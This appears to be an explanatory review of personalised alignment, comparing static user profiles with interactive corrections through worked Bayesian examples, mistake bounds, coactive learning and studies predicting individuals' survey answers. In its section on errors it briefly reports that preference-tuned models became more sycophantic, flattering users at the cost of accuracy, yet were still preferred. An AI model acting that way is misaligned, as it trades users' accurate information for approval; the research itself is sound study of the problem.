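# Learning what one person wants: static descriptions compared with interactive correction

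## Descriptions and corrections as sources of information about a person

Personalised alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on the preferences of the individual it serves, within limits that apply to all users. Most current work on it concerns assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Such an assistant can learn what a person wants either by starting from a description of her or by acting and then adjusting to her response.

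In an invented example, a woman sets up an assistant with the profile "doctor, likes concise answers". For months this works well. She asks about drug interactions for her patients and gets two lines of terminology. Then she pastes in her own biopsy report, asks what it means, and again gets two lines of terminology. She replies that this is no use to her and that she wants someone to take her through it slowly. The profile was accurate, but it didn't specify that her preference for concise answers applied to her work.

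Human doctors can make the same mistake when they treat other doctors. *Doctors' experiences when treating doctor–patients* (Hutton, Kay and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, found that they may explain too little because they assume the patient already knows, and that the patient may be too embarrassed to ask. Only 12 of the articles were research studies, so the review provides little evidence of how often this happens. *Do they think I'm good enough?* (Hutton, Kay and colleagues, 2024) later reported interviews with 26 general practitioners. One said they give colleagues "maybe not as much explanation". Another explains everything from the beginning because a colleague who doesn't follow will never say so. This second doctor treats neither the description "doctor" nor the patient's silence as proof that the patient understands.

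### What the system is trying to estimate

A preference model is whatever a system uses to predict which of several outputs or actions a given person would prefer. It can be a sentence in a file or a large set of learned numbers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the target as a function r(x, y, u), which scores a response y to a request x for a user u. The system should choose the responses with the highest expected score for each user. Nobody observes r directly, so every preference model is an estimate of it. In the doctor's case, u stays the same while x changes, and the ranking of short and long answers reverses, which a profile that describes only u cannot capture.

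A static description is information about a person that is fixed before the task and does not change in response to what the system does. Interactive correction is information the person gives in response to the system's actions or questions, which the system uses to revise its model of them. It can come before the system acts, as the answer to a clarifying question about something the system has identified as uncertain, or afterwards, as a post-action correction in which the person says that the action was wrong or how it was wrong.

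The timing matters because a system asks only when it detects that it lacks information. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented user, Kate, and a household robot. On the first day the robot asks which drink she likes, and she says Coke. On the second day it brings Coke, but she is sleepy and tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now wants coffee. The robot asked on the first day because it had no stored preference. On the other two days it had an answer in memory and no reason to ask, so only a complaint could correct it. The doctor's assistant also had no reason to ask, because its profile appeared to cover the case.

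### Forms of description and forms of feedback

Descriptions of a person vary in detail, and demographics give the least. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people returned two years after they had first rated chatbot answers, and one of the assistants they tried used facts such as age, gender and employment status. A self-written profile adds whatever the person thinks is worth mentioning, which may not be much. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 12 people described the app screens they usually like, and the median description was 28 words long. Surveys use the same long list of questions for everyone, so they cover matters the person would not have raised. Interviews, which lasted two hours in one study, let the person explain how those matters are connected.

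Stated preferences fit awkwardly on this scale because they are often short but directly describe what the system needs to know. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then rated answers in live conversations, which let researchers track where the ratings differed from the stated preferences. "Doctor" is not a preference, so the system has to infer one from it. Guan, Wu and colleagues make this their main distinction in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), separating explicit preferences, which people state, from implicit ones, which a system must infer from demographics, writing or behaviour. They argue that explicit preferences are precise but scarce, since people may be reluctant to state them, unable to put them into words, or unaware of them.

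Feedback can take the form of answers to questions, ratings, choices between outputs, edits and verbal corrections, and these differ a good deal in what they reveal. A rating shows how much someone liked an answer, but not why. A choice between two answers shows only which one the user preferred. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that the choice could rest on either content or presentation, and that a system often has only five to fifteen choices per user to work from. An edit shows the wording the user wanted and exactly where the system got it wrong, but the user has to do the rewriting. A verbal correction can express both the preference and the condition under which it applies, as Kate's remark about tea did. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *UPSHIFT* that many wishes become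 visible only when a user has seen a first answer and asks for changes.

### Where the information comes from and where it is kept

Whatever the source of its information about a person, a system can keep that information as text in the prompt (the material a model receives along with each request), as records in an external memory that it searches when needed, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The doctor's complaint could become a new line in her profile, a record that the system retrieves when she mentions her own health, or a training example. Wang and colleagues instead store the difference between the model's internal states for a first answer and those for the revised answer, averaged over a user's sessions, and add it when the model answers her next question.

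Studies often change both the source of information about a person and the way it is stored, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the result. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) kept the source fixed. It used the histories of active members of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. The model had to pick out the reply that had persuaded the writer of a new post. On an average of four ranking measures, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 26.6 with no personal information and 27.1 with a text summary of the poster's history. It scored 31.2 with weights tuned on that history for this task, but only 24.5 with weights tuned by SimPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. Scores based on the same history therefore differed by almost seven points, and the lowest was worse than the score with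 no personal information. The comparison somewhat favours the highest-scoring method, because only that method trained the model to match posts with persuasive replies.

Even within the prompt, the form of the information about a person affects how well a model predicts her preferences. Ryan and colleagues predicted which of two answers PRISM participants had preferred, using the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Demographics gave 53.9%, a written persona that the model had distilled from each person's earlier choices gave 53.8%, and a selection of the earlier choices themselves gave 57.8%. The personas had lost useful information, so a study that tested only them would have wrongly concluded that behaviour reveals no more than demographics do. The personas were also rather generic. A second language model judged that 56% of them strongly matched the stated wishes of the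 person they came from, but 46 to 47% also strongly matched the wishes of a random stranger. *FinPerMA* (2026), a test built on generated life histories and conversations about personal finance, similarly found that condensed profiles often kept the facts about a user but dropped the cues to her preferences.

*PRISM-X* shows how hard it is to separate the effect of where information about a person comes from and the effect of where it is stored. Its participants preferred models with weights tuned on PRISM ratings to models that received information about them in the prompt. But some of those prompts contained only demographics, so both the source of the information and where it was stored differed from the tuned models. A cleaner comparison is between prompts with only demographics and prompts that added a summary of the person's stated wishes, conversations and ratings. The results for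 these two kinds of prompt differed very little. That could mean that ratings add little to what demographics reveal about a person. Given Ryan and colleagues' result, it could just as well mean that the summary lost information the ratings contained.

### Cases in between

Some information belongs partly to both sources. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer that generated follow-up questions in response to each answer. The interview was interactive, but the transcript counts as a static description because later wrong predictions did not change it, though it was better tailored to the person than a questionnaire could be. Ryan and colleagues turned feedback into personas, each a paragraph about the user. Old chat logs are also hard to classify. Liang and colleagues class a system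 as static if it processes such logs once and then only reads from the result.

Interactive correction differs from a static description in that the person's next objection can still change the model. A profile distilled from a thousand past corrections is a static description if nothing updates it afterwards. It can have the weaknesses of both sources, because it contains only what happened to come up in past conversations and goes out of date like any other description.

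### Why averaging over people makes this an alignment question

Ordinary preference training largely ignores differences between individuals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training teaches the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). The standard formula gives each answer a single value v(a) and sets the probability that a beats b at e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b)). It has no term for who is judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the learned values rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule which here ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they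 win.

Their example is a college-admissions assistant that serves mostly high-income families and learns to leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that leaving the grant out is worth 1 unit to each of the 80% of customers who do not need it, and that mentioning it is worth 10 units to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, at 2 units compared with 0.8. But it loses four out of five pairwise comparisons, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and not how much it matters to her.

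A system can thus do what its training rewarded and still fail the person using it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, concludes that RLHF serves an average user who may not exist, and that alignment research has to say whom a system is aligned for. She makes a strong case that averages hide real differences, but it is less clear how much current methods gain by tuning to individuals. Kirk and colleagues found that a model tuned to each participant's own ratings did only marginally better than one tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. They suggest this is partly because people with different wants also write different requests, so a model trained on pooled ratings can pick up some of the variation from the request alone.

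### The errors to look for

Descriptions can fail by omission. Peng and colleagues found that the features of a screen that mattered to people depended on which screens they were comparing, so a profile written beforehand would omit many of those features. A description can also invite a group stereotype, as when a system treats "doctor" as a full account of one doctor. In a misstatement, the person does address the matter, but her words do not fit what she later chooses. Some of Peng and colleagues' participants said they liked minimal screens but sometimes picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. The biopsy report went wrong because context was missing. A description can also become stale through preference drift, a change over time in what the person prefers, such as Kate's move from tea to coffee.

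A system that learns from corrections makes mistakes early on, because the user can only correct something that has already gone wrong. Clarifying questions prevent some of these mistakes but take up the user's time. The system can also overgeneralise a correction by applying it to situations the user didn't mean it for. After the biopsy exchange, for example, the assistant starts giving the doctor slow, gentle explanations of her patients' drug doses. Feedback also doesn't cover situations the user has never encountered with the system, so a hundred exchanges about prescriptions reveal little about how she would want to hear bad news.

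Ratings are also noisy. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judge that someone in this position has no preference to report and gives a number because the task requires one. They also looked at 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by a single person, and in 136 of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Survey answers are noisy too, so researchers compare predictions with test-retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers.

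The last candidate is learning to please. A system that adjusts to approval may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Kirk and colleagues' tuned models became more sycophantic, but people still preferred them.

Whether a study can detect these errors depends on who supplied the preferences. Many experiments use a simulated user, a language model or program that plays a person with assigned preferences. In PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark used in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user's preferences, the conversations and the correct answers all come from a written persona record. The full record cannot misstate the user's preferences, because it defines them. Simulated users also need not waver as people do. Kirk and colleagues repeated their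 experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models, but it matched individual people's judgements far less well than those people matched themselves.

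## What theory says each source can and cannot reveal

To prove how quickly a system could learn a user's preference, a mathematician assumes that the user has a definite preference and that the user's words and actions depend on it in a specified way. The proof involves no real or simulated user. The results are exact, but they apply to real users only to the extent that the assumptions do.

### Descriptions as priors and corrections as evidence

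Bayes' rule combines both sources in one calculation. The description supplies the prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis about the person before she has reacted to anything. When she makes a correction, the system treats it as evidence and multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the chance that she would have made that correction if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

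Suppose a profile leaves three hypotheses about a user: she always wants short answers (probability 0.3), she wants them only when rushed (0.3), or she wants long answers (0.4). On a rushed day she says "shorter", which has a likelihood of 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.04, and dividing these by their sum, 0.58, gives the new probabilities. On a calm day she asks for more detail, which has likelihoods of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9 under the three hypotheses.

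| Hypothesis | Prior | After "shorter" on a rushed day | After "more detail" on a calm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants short answers | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Wants short answers only when rushed | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Wants long answers | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The rushed-day correction counts heavily against "wants long answers", but it can't distinguish "always short" from "short only when rushed", because both predict it equally well. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only by the ratio of their likelihoods, which here is 0.9/0.9, or 1. A hundred more complaints on rushed days would leave the odds even. The calm-day request has a ratio of 0.8/0.05, so a single request moves the odds to 16 to 1.

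Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem experimental unidentifiability. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what she does. Two accounts of what she wants can both fit everything she has done so far and still imply different choices in other situations. Observing her again in the same situation doesn't help, but observing her in a different one can. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system that can set any task and watch the person do it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn every one of her reward values to within ε. This is a good argument for clarifying questions, since a system can ask about calm days without waiting for one.

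The strength of the prior also matters. If the profile had given "always short" a probability of 0.9 and each alternative 0.05, the same two corrections would have left "always short" at 0.50 and "short only when rushed" at 0.44. A confident description takes more corrections to overturn, which is an advantage when the description is right.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested description-based priors on real people's choices, using six survey datasets and one of actual trips in London. They described the choice and the person to a language model and asked it for trade-offs, such as how much that person would pay to save an hour of travel. They centred a prior on its answers and updated it with the person's choices. Before any updating, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed one. On most of the datasets, though, a prior based only on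 the description of the choice did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from knowing what people in general want from a train or a credit card. The plausible ranges the model gave were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold, and in the end they used a fixed, broad spread instead.

### How mistakes accumulate when preferences change

Liang and colleagues, whose example was Kate and her household robot, also prove bounds on the number of mistakes such a system makes. In each of their model's T rounds, one action is right given the user's current preferences, and any other action counts as a mistake. Her preferences change at most K times. A round is ambiguous if even the best guess from what the system knows would be wrong with at least some fixed probability, and γ is the share of ambiguous rounds.

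If a system sees no ambiguity, and so never asks, and also ignores corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The proof uses a user who wants action 0 up to some round and action 1 from then on, with the change equally likely to come at any round. Nothing the system observes depends on when the change comes, so its actions can't depend on it either. In round t, action 1 is wrong with probability (T − t)/T and action 0 with probability t/T. Even if the system always picks the action less likely to be wrong, it makes about T/4 mistakes on average. A system that accepts corrections makes at most K mistakes over K changes, because the user's complaint after each change reveals what to do until the next one.

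Liang and colleagues hold the preferences fixed when they analyze clarifying questions. A system that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to γT, which follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous round. Suppose instead that the system asks k questions in each ambiguous round, each with m possible answers, and that every answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of its previous value. After k questions that probability is at most m^−k, so the expected number of mistakes in ambiguous rounds is at most γT·m^−k.

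Adding the mistakes from the two kinds of round gives a combined bound on the order of K + γT·m^−k. With 1,000 rounds, four changes, a fifth of the rounds ambiguous, and two questions with four possible answers in each ambiguous round, this comes to 4 + 200/16, or 16.5 mistakes. By the argument above, a system that ignored corrections would make about 250 mistakes after a single change.

### How far the assumptions hold

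The bound counts mistakes but not questions. Liang and colleagues note that the second term almost disappears if k grows with the logarithm of T, but in this example that means about five questions in each of 200 rounds. If a question burdens the user a tenth as much as a mistake, two questions per ambiguous round give the lowest total burden. Liang and colleagues allow only one in their experiments, to reflect how much users dislike being asked.

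The assumption about answers is also stronger than it sounds. Suppose a user wants one of 16 equally likely drinks, and a four-answer question narrows these to four. The best guess is still wrong three times in four, whereas the assumption would put the error below one in four. A second such question identifies the drink. Good questions divide the number of possibilities by m, but the chance of a mistake can stay high until few possibilities remain, so a single question may help much less than the formula suggests.

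The proof that corrections are necessary also has a gap. If the system knew that the change was equally likely to come at any round, halfway through it would assign a 50% chance to the old preference still holding. By the definition above, that round is ambiguous, and the system should ask. The proof therefore covers only systems that treat a stored preference as certain. A more cautious system could ask every few rounds whether the preference still holds. With 1,000 rounds, four changes and each question counted as a tenth of a mistake, the best interval is five rounds, which means 200 questions and at most 16 mistakes, equivalent to 36 mistakes. Corrections aren't strictly necessary, but they reduce this total to four if users give them.

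Users often won't object to a mistake. If a user objects to each mistake with probability q, the system makes 1/q mistakes on average before it learns of a change, and the average total for K changes rises from K to K/q. At q = 0.2, four changes lead to an average of 20 mistakes. When doctors are patients themselves and are too embarrassed to say they haven't followed an explanation, q is close to zero and mistakes again grow with T. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a confused user may give a wrong correction, which their framework has no specific way to handle.

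K stays small only if the system can store conditions. For example, Kate wants tea when she is sleepy and Coke when she is awake. A system that records only "prefers tea" will be wrong when she is next awake, and if it then records "prefers Coke", it will be wrong the next time she is sleepy. Each change of context counts as a change of preference, so K grows with T.

The most generous assumption is that one correction reveals everything the system needs until the next change. If instead the preference has d independent attributes, such as length, tone and layout, and each correction reveals only one, then a change that makes all d out of date can lead to d mistakes. The bound weakens to the order of dK + γT·m^−k. With ten attributes and four changes, the first term rises from 4 to 40. Feedback in Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation is of this weaker kind, since it identifies only the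 feature that made a product unacceptable.

Even then, the user has to say which attribute was wrong. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, calculate how much this reduces the number of tests needed. They represent a user's wishes as a few fixed requirements hidden among H candidates. If feedback shows only whether the output contradicts the requirements that the system is testing, the number of tests grows in proportion to H, leaving aside logarithmic factors. If feedback also names a missing requirement with probability at least p, the number grows with the number of true requirements divided by p. With five true requirements, 500 candidates and p = 0.5, that ratio is 10, compared with an H of 500.

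Li and colleagues' algorithm tests each named requirement by producing outputs that satisfy it, and adopts the requirement only if several rounds of feedback don't contradict it. In a controlled film-recommendation task, where the test rather than a person set the requirements, the algorithm succeeded 73% of the time within 20 recommendations, against at most 42% for the prompting methods they tried. Testing a requirement over several rounds protects against misreading a correction, but it does little to prevent overgeneralising one, because repeated tests in one situation can't show whether the requirement holds in another.

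Even with full demonstrations, the number of mistakes still grows with d. Amin and colleagues also study a person with d fixed weights who shows the system the best behaviour for a task whenever its own falls short by more than ε. If the tasks can come in any order, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε). Their proof of the lower limit uses an adversary who sets tasks that each depend on a single weight and that the system has about an even chance of getting wrong. Each demonstration then halves the uncertainty about that weight and reveals nothing about the others.

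Independence between preferences is the pessimistic case, however. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. Their system learns these correlations from other people's complete profiles, so it can use one answer to predict attributes it never asked about. This saves questions for typical users, but the system assigns an unusual user other people's preferences wherever she hasn't yet stated her own.

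### Corrections that only improve an output

Many corrections reveal a better action but not the best one. A user who shortens a draft may stop when it is good enough, and someone who rejects a suggested film may rent another without finding the one she would like best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, prove that a system can learn from such partial improvements.

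In their model, the value of output y in context x is w*·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of the output in that context and w* holds the weight the user gives each feature. The system keeps an estimate w, which starts at zero, and shows the output that scores highest under w. The user returns a better one, ȳ. The system then adds φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to w, which raises the weights of features the user added and lowers those of features she removed, so the weight on length falls if she cuts a text by half.

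Regret is the difference in value between the best possible output and the one shown. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction α of that gap, apart from a shortfall ξ in rounds where it doesn't. If no φ is longer than R, then after T rounds

average regret ≤ (sum of the shortfalls ξ) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

The proof uses the length of w to limit the total improvement from the user's corrections. The shown output had the highest score under w, so an update never has a positive component along w. Since each update also has length at most 2R, the length of w after T rounds is at most 2R√T. The total improvement equals w·w*, which can't exceed the length of w times the length of w*, so it is at most 2R√T·‖w*‖. This also limits the total regret, because each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from the shortfalls.

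Small improvements are enough to learn from, but learning from them is slow. With R and ‖w*‖ both equal to 1 and no shortfalls, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 after 1,600 rounds if each correction closes half the gap, and after 40,000 rounds if it closes a tenth. These are worst-case figures, but Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Guarantees can be weaker when less is known about the feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes only minimal assumptions about verbal feedback, and its main bound lets total regret grow as T^(3/4), compared with √T in the bound above.

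Random errors in a user's corrections needn't do lasting harm, because Shivaswamy and Joachims prove the same bound for corrections that improve the output only on average. But if users regularly make outputs worse by their own standards, the shortfall term in the bound doesn't shrink as T grows. The bound also requires w* to stay the same, so it doesn't cover cases where preferences drift or the system changes what its user wants.

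Shivaswamy and Joachims tested how often real feedback improves a ranking, using recorded Google searches by 16 students who were answering ten questions. They moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new order with the original. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The rest showed no difference, mostly because the clicks left the order unchanged. Five assessors, not the students, judged how relevant each result was, so the study is better evidence that clicks show what is generally useful than that they show what an individual student preferred.

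### Corrections as choices among alternatives

The meaning of a correction depends on what else the person could have said. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general method on this. They treat any piece of feedback c as a choice from a set of options, and a grounding function ψ translates each option into the behaviour it would lead to. If r is the reward that the person assigns to behaviour, she chooses c with probability

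e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of e^(β·r(ψ(c′))) over all the options c′).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best. The formula gives the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule, which were given in the worked example above.

Suppose an assistant writes 400 words and the user says "shorter", which would bring the answer down to 200. Her ideal length might be 200 words or 50. Let her reward fall by 1 for every 100 words away from her ideal, and set β to 1. If her only alternative was to say nothing, "shorter" has a probability of 0.88 in both cases, so it gives no evidence about which length she wants. If she could also have said "much shorter" and got 50 words, the probability of "shorter" is 0.74 if she wants 200 words and 0.18 if she wants 50, so it is evidence for 200 words by about four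 to one. An interface with a single "shorter" button thus collects less information than a text box, even from users who would type the same word. A system that assumes the wrong set of options will draw the wrong conclusion, a risk Jeon and colleagues warn of because nobody observes the options a person considered.

The same reasoning prevents some absurdly literal readings. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

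A description also fits this scheme and doesn't have to be treated as a prior. Jeon and colleagues treat a written objective as something its designer chose because it led to good behaviour in the situations she was designing for. It is evidence about those situations but leaves much uncertain about others. The doctor's "likes concise answers" is therefore strong evidence about questions from her work and weak evidence about her own biopsy report. The system could have been unsure what she wanted for the report and asked her.

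Jeon and colleagues combine sources by multiplying their likelihoods, which is valid only if the sources are independent given the true preference. A user who wrongly believes that she likes minimal screens may say so in her profile and again when she comments on a design, and multiplying the likelihoods then counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Her actual choices would be a better check on her profile than her comments.

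### When the true preference is not among the hypotheses

All these methods look for the best hypothesis on a list. Suppose the user in the worked example wants short answers about work and long answers about private matters, a preference that is not on the list. Suppose also that she happened to ask about work on the rushed day and about a private matter on the calm day. "Short only when rushed" then reaches 0.81 although it is false, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses. On a later calm day, she says "shorter" to an answer about work. If the likelihoods are 0.9 for "always short" and 0.05 for each of the others, the probability of "always short" rises from 0.05 to 0.49. It will fall again after her next private question.

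Before rescaling, the three products add up to the probability that the system had given to the correction it then received. A low sum is a warning, but rescaling discards the sum. It was 0.58 for the rushed day, 0.46 for the request for more detail, and only 0.09 for the latest correction.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar signal. People correct a robot arm by pushing it while it carries a cup, and the robot adjusts the weights of the features in its model, such as the distance from the table. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it for each correction by comparing the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient,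 so the estimate of β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but with far more effort than lowering it required. The estimate is then low, and the robot barely changes its weights.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) deals with the related problem that a push often changes features the person didn't mean to change. Its robot assumes the person means to change one feature with each push, works out which is most likely, and updates only that one. This helps if the robot's model includes the intended feature, but otherwise the robot will update the wrong one.

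Bobu and colleagues tested their method with 12 people. The experimenters supplied the preferences by showing each participant the path the robot should learn. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the intended path than using a fixed β. When it had the feature, the two versions did equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot any higher on understanding or completing the task. This is consistent with the method, which stops the robot from learning something false but can't teach it a feature it lacks.

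The method can also fail without warning. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop, which some of the paths also happened to avoid. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The same problem arises with the user who seems to want short answers when rushed but really wants them for work.

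Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem for learners with many hypotheses, since some hypothesis may fit any single correction by accident. Only many varied corrections can show that no hypothesis fits them all. A poor fit could still mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that people don't make corrections the way the formula assumes, and their method can't distinguish the two. An assistant that stores preferences as text has a similar problem. It can write down almost any condition, including "short for work, long for private matters", but it can just as easily write down a wrong one that fits the latest complaint.

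## How well descriptions predict real individuals

A description is useful as a prior only if it predicts something about the person. To test this, researchers can describe a real person to a language model and ask it to predict answers of hers that it hasn't seen. Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 US adults, using several kinds of description, from five demographic facts to a two-hour interview. The participants gave all the answers themselves rather than having preferences assigned to them.

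### From interview to prediction

In the summer of 2024, each participant talked to the AI interviewer. It followed a script about their life story and current issues, and added an average of 82 follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

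To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 one description of her, up to four questions at a time, and an instruction to answer exactly as she would. The two shortest descriptions were a list of five facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party) and a paragraph she had written about herself as if to a stranger. The three longer ones were her answers to the other survey questions, her interview transcript, and both combined. The researchers always withheld the answer being predicted, and when the model was predicting a personality trait, they withheld all her answers about that trait.

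Some interview questions nearly duplicated survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, with GPT-4.1 doing the first pass and people checking its results. They dropped 27 GSS questions, leaving 150. Keeping the 27 would have raised the interview's score by three points.

Participants still answered some of the remaining questions without being asked. For example, someone who says she has been on disability for 17 years also reveals that she has no supervisor at work. By Claude's own count, the average transcript stated the answer to about a tenth of the questions and implied it for almost another third. Using these answers to make predictions is legitimate, but it means the scores partly measure how much of the survey the interview happened to cover. On the questions it didn't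 cover, predictions based on the interview were still about five points more accurate than those based on demographics.

### What each description added

| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
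| Both, with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from the short descriptions were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Finding the most common answer requires a survey of the whole sample, which the model hadn't seen, so it evidently knew a good deal about what Americans tend to say. But it learned very little from the short descriptions about how one American differs from the rest. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also asked for a probability for each possible answer. On a standard score for such forecasts, those based on demographics did 3% better than the sample's overall distribution of answers, and those based on the interview and survey answers together did 28% better.

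The self-written paragraphs show why short descriptions lose so much predictive accuracy. One participant wrote about being 20, living in New York with both parents and a younger sister, and liking sports, nature and new restaurants. A description like this can be accurate but nearly useless for predicting answers on subjects it leaves out, such as gun permits or trust in banks. The paragraphs predicted answers to political questions less accurately than demographics, which included party and ideology, but they were more accurate on questions about facts and behaviour.

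A shorter description can predict almost as well. When Park and colleagues kept only a random fifth of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, still retaining about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Reducing the transcript to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so what people talked about mattered far more than how they phrased it. The interview was more informative about the facts of people's lives, and the survey was more informative about their attitudes, which explains why the two together did better than either alone.

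The fine-tuned model, the open Qwen3.5-27B, had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting, an advantage an assistant will rarely have. The training by itself contributed little, since the same procedure with demographics alone reached only 62.2%.

A good enough model of a person could beat the retest figure of 79.5%, so the 72.8% shouldn't be read as close to the maximum. For example, someone who would answer "yes" nine times in ten agrees with herself only 82% of the time, while a system that always predicts "yes" for her is right 90% of the time.

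### Choices with money at stake

The games gave a very different result. In one, participants decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In another, each of four players chose how much of $4 to put into a pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. With all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers combined, a difference small enough to be chance. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so their choices were somewhat stable, but the two-hour interview didn't help the model predict them.

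One explanation is that the interviews covered the wrong things. Claude found a basis for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. Better questions would fix the first problem, but the second calls for observing what people do. We can't tell from the study which problem matters more.

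Park and colleagues connect the failure with what they call hyper-rationality, simulated people's tendency to favour the most profitable choice more than real people do. Richer descriptions did not reduce this tendency, which scored 0.043 with them and 0.042 with demographics. (The participants' own second round of choices scored 0.013.) The term doesn't fit the trust game, however, in which a player sends money to a second player, the researchers triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. Second players returned 47% on average, so sending everything was the most profitable choice. Real participants sent 68% of their money, and the simulations with the richest descriptions sent only 52%.

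Claude's tendency to stay close to a default explains this better than excess rationality does. With no information about the person, Claude sent half the money in the trust game and put half into the shared pot, and the richest descriptions moved these averages by only a few points. They had a larger effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. Simulations based on demographics cooperated 98% of the time, those with the interview and survey answers 70%, and real participants 64%.

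### Questions unlike the description

Park and two coauthors of the study co-founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, so results from other groups are particularly valuable. Many of these come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building "digital twins", which are language models prompted to answer as particular people. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that 2,058 people each answered 500 questions, and that researchers hold back 88 of the questions for testing. The dataset's creators reported that the twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved in reproducing their own answers on a retest. However, they hadn't checked how accurate predictions based on demographics alone would be.

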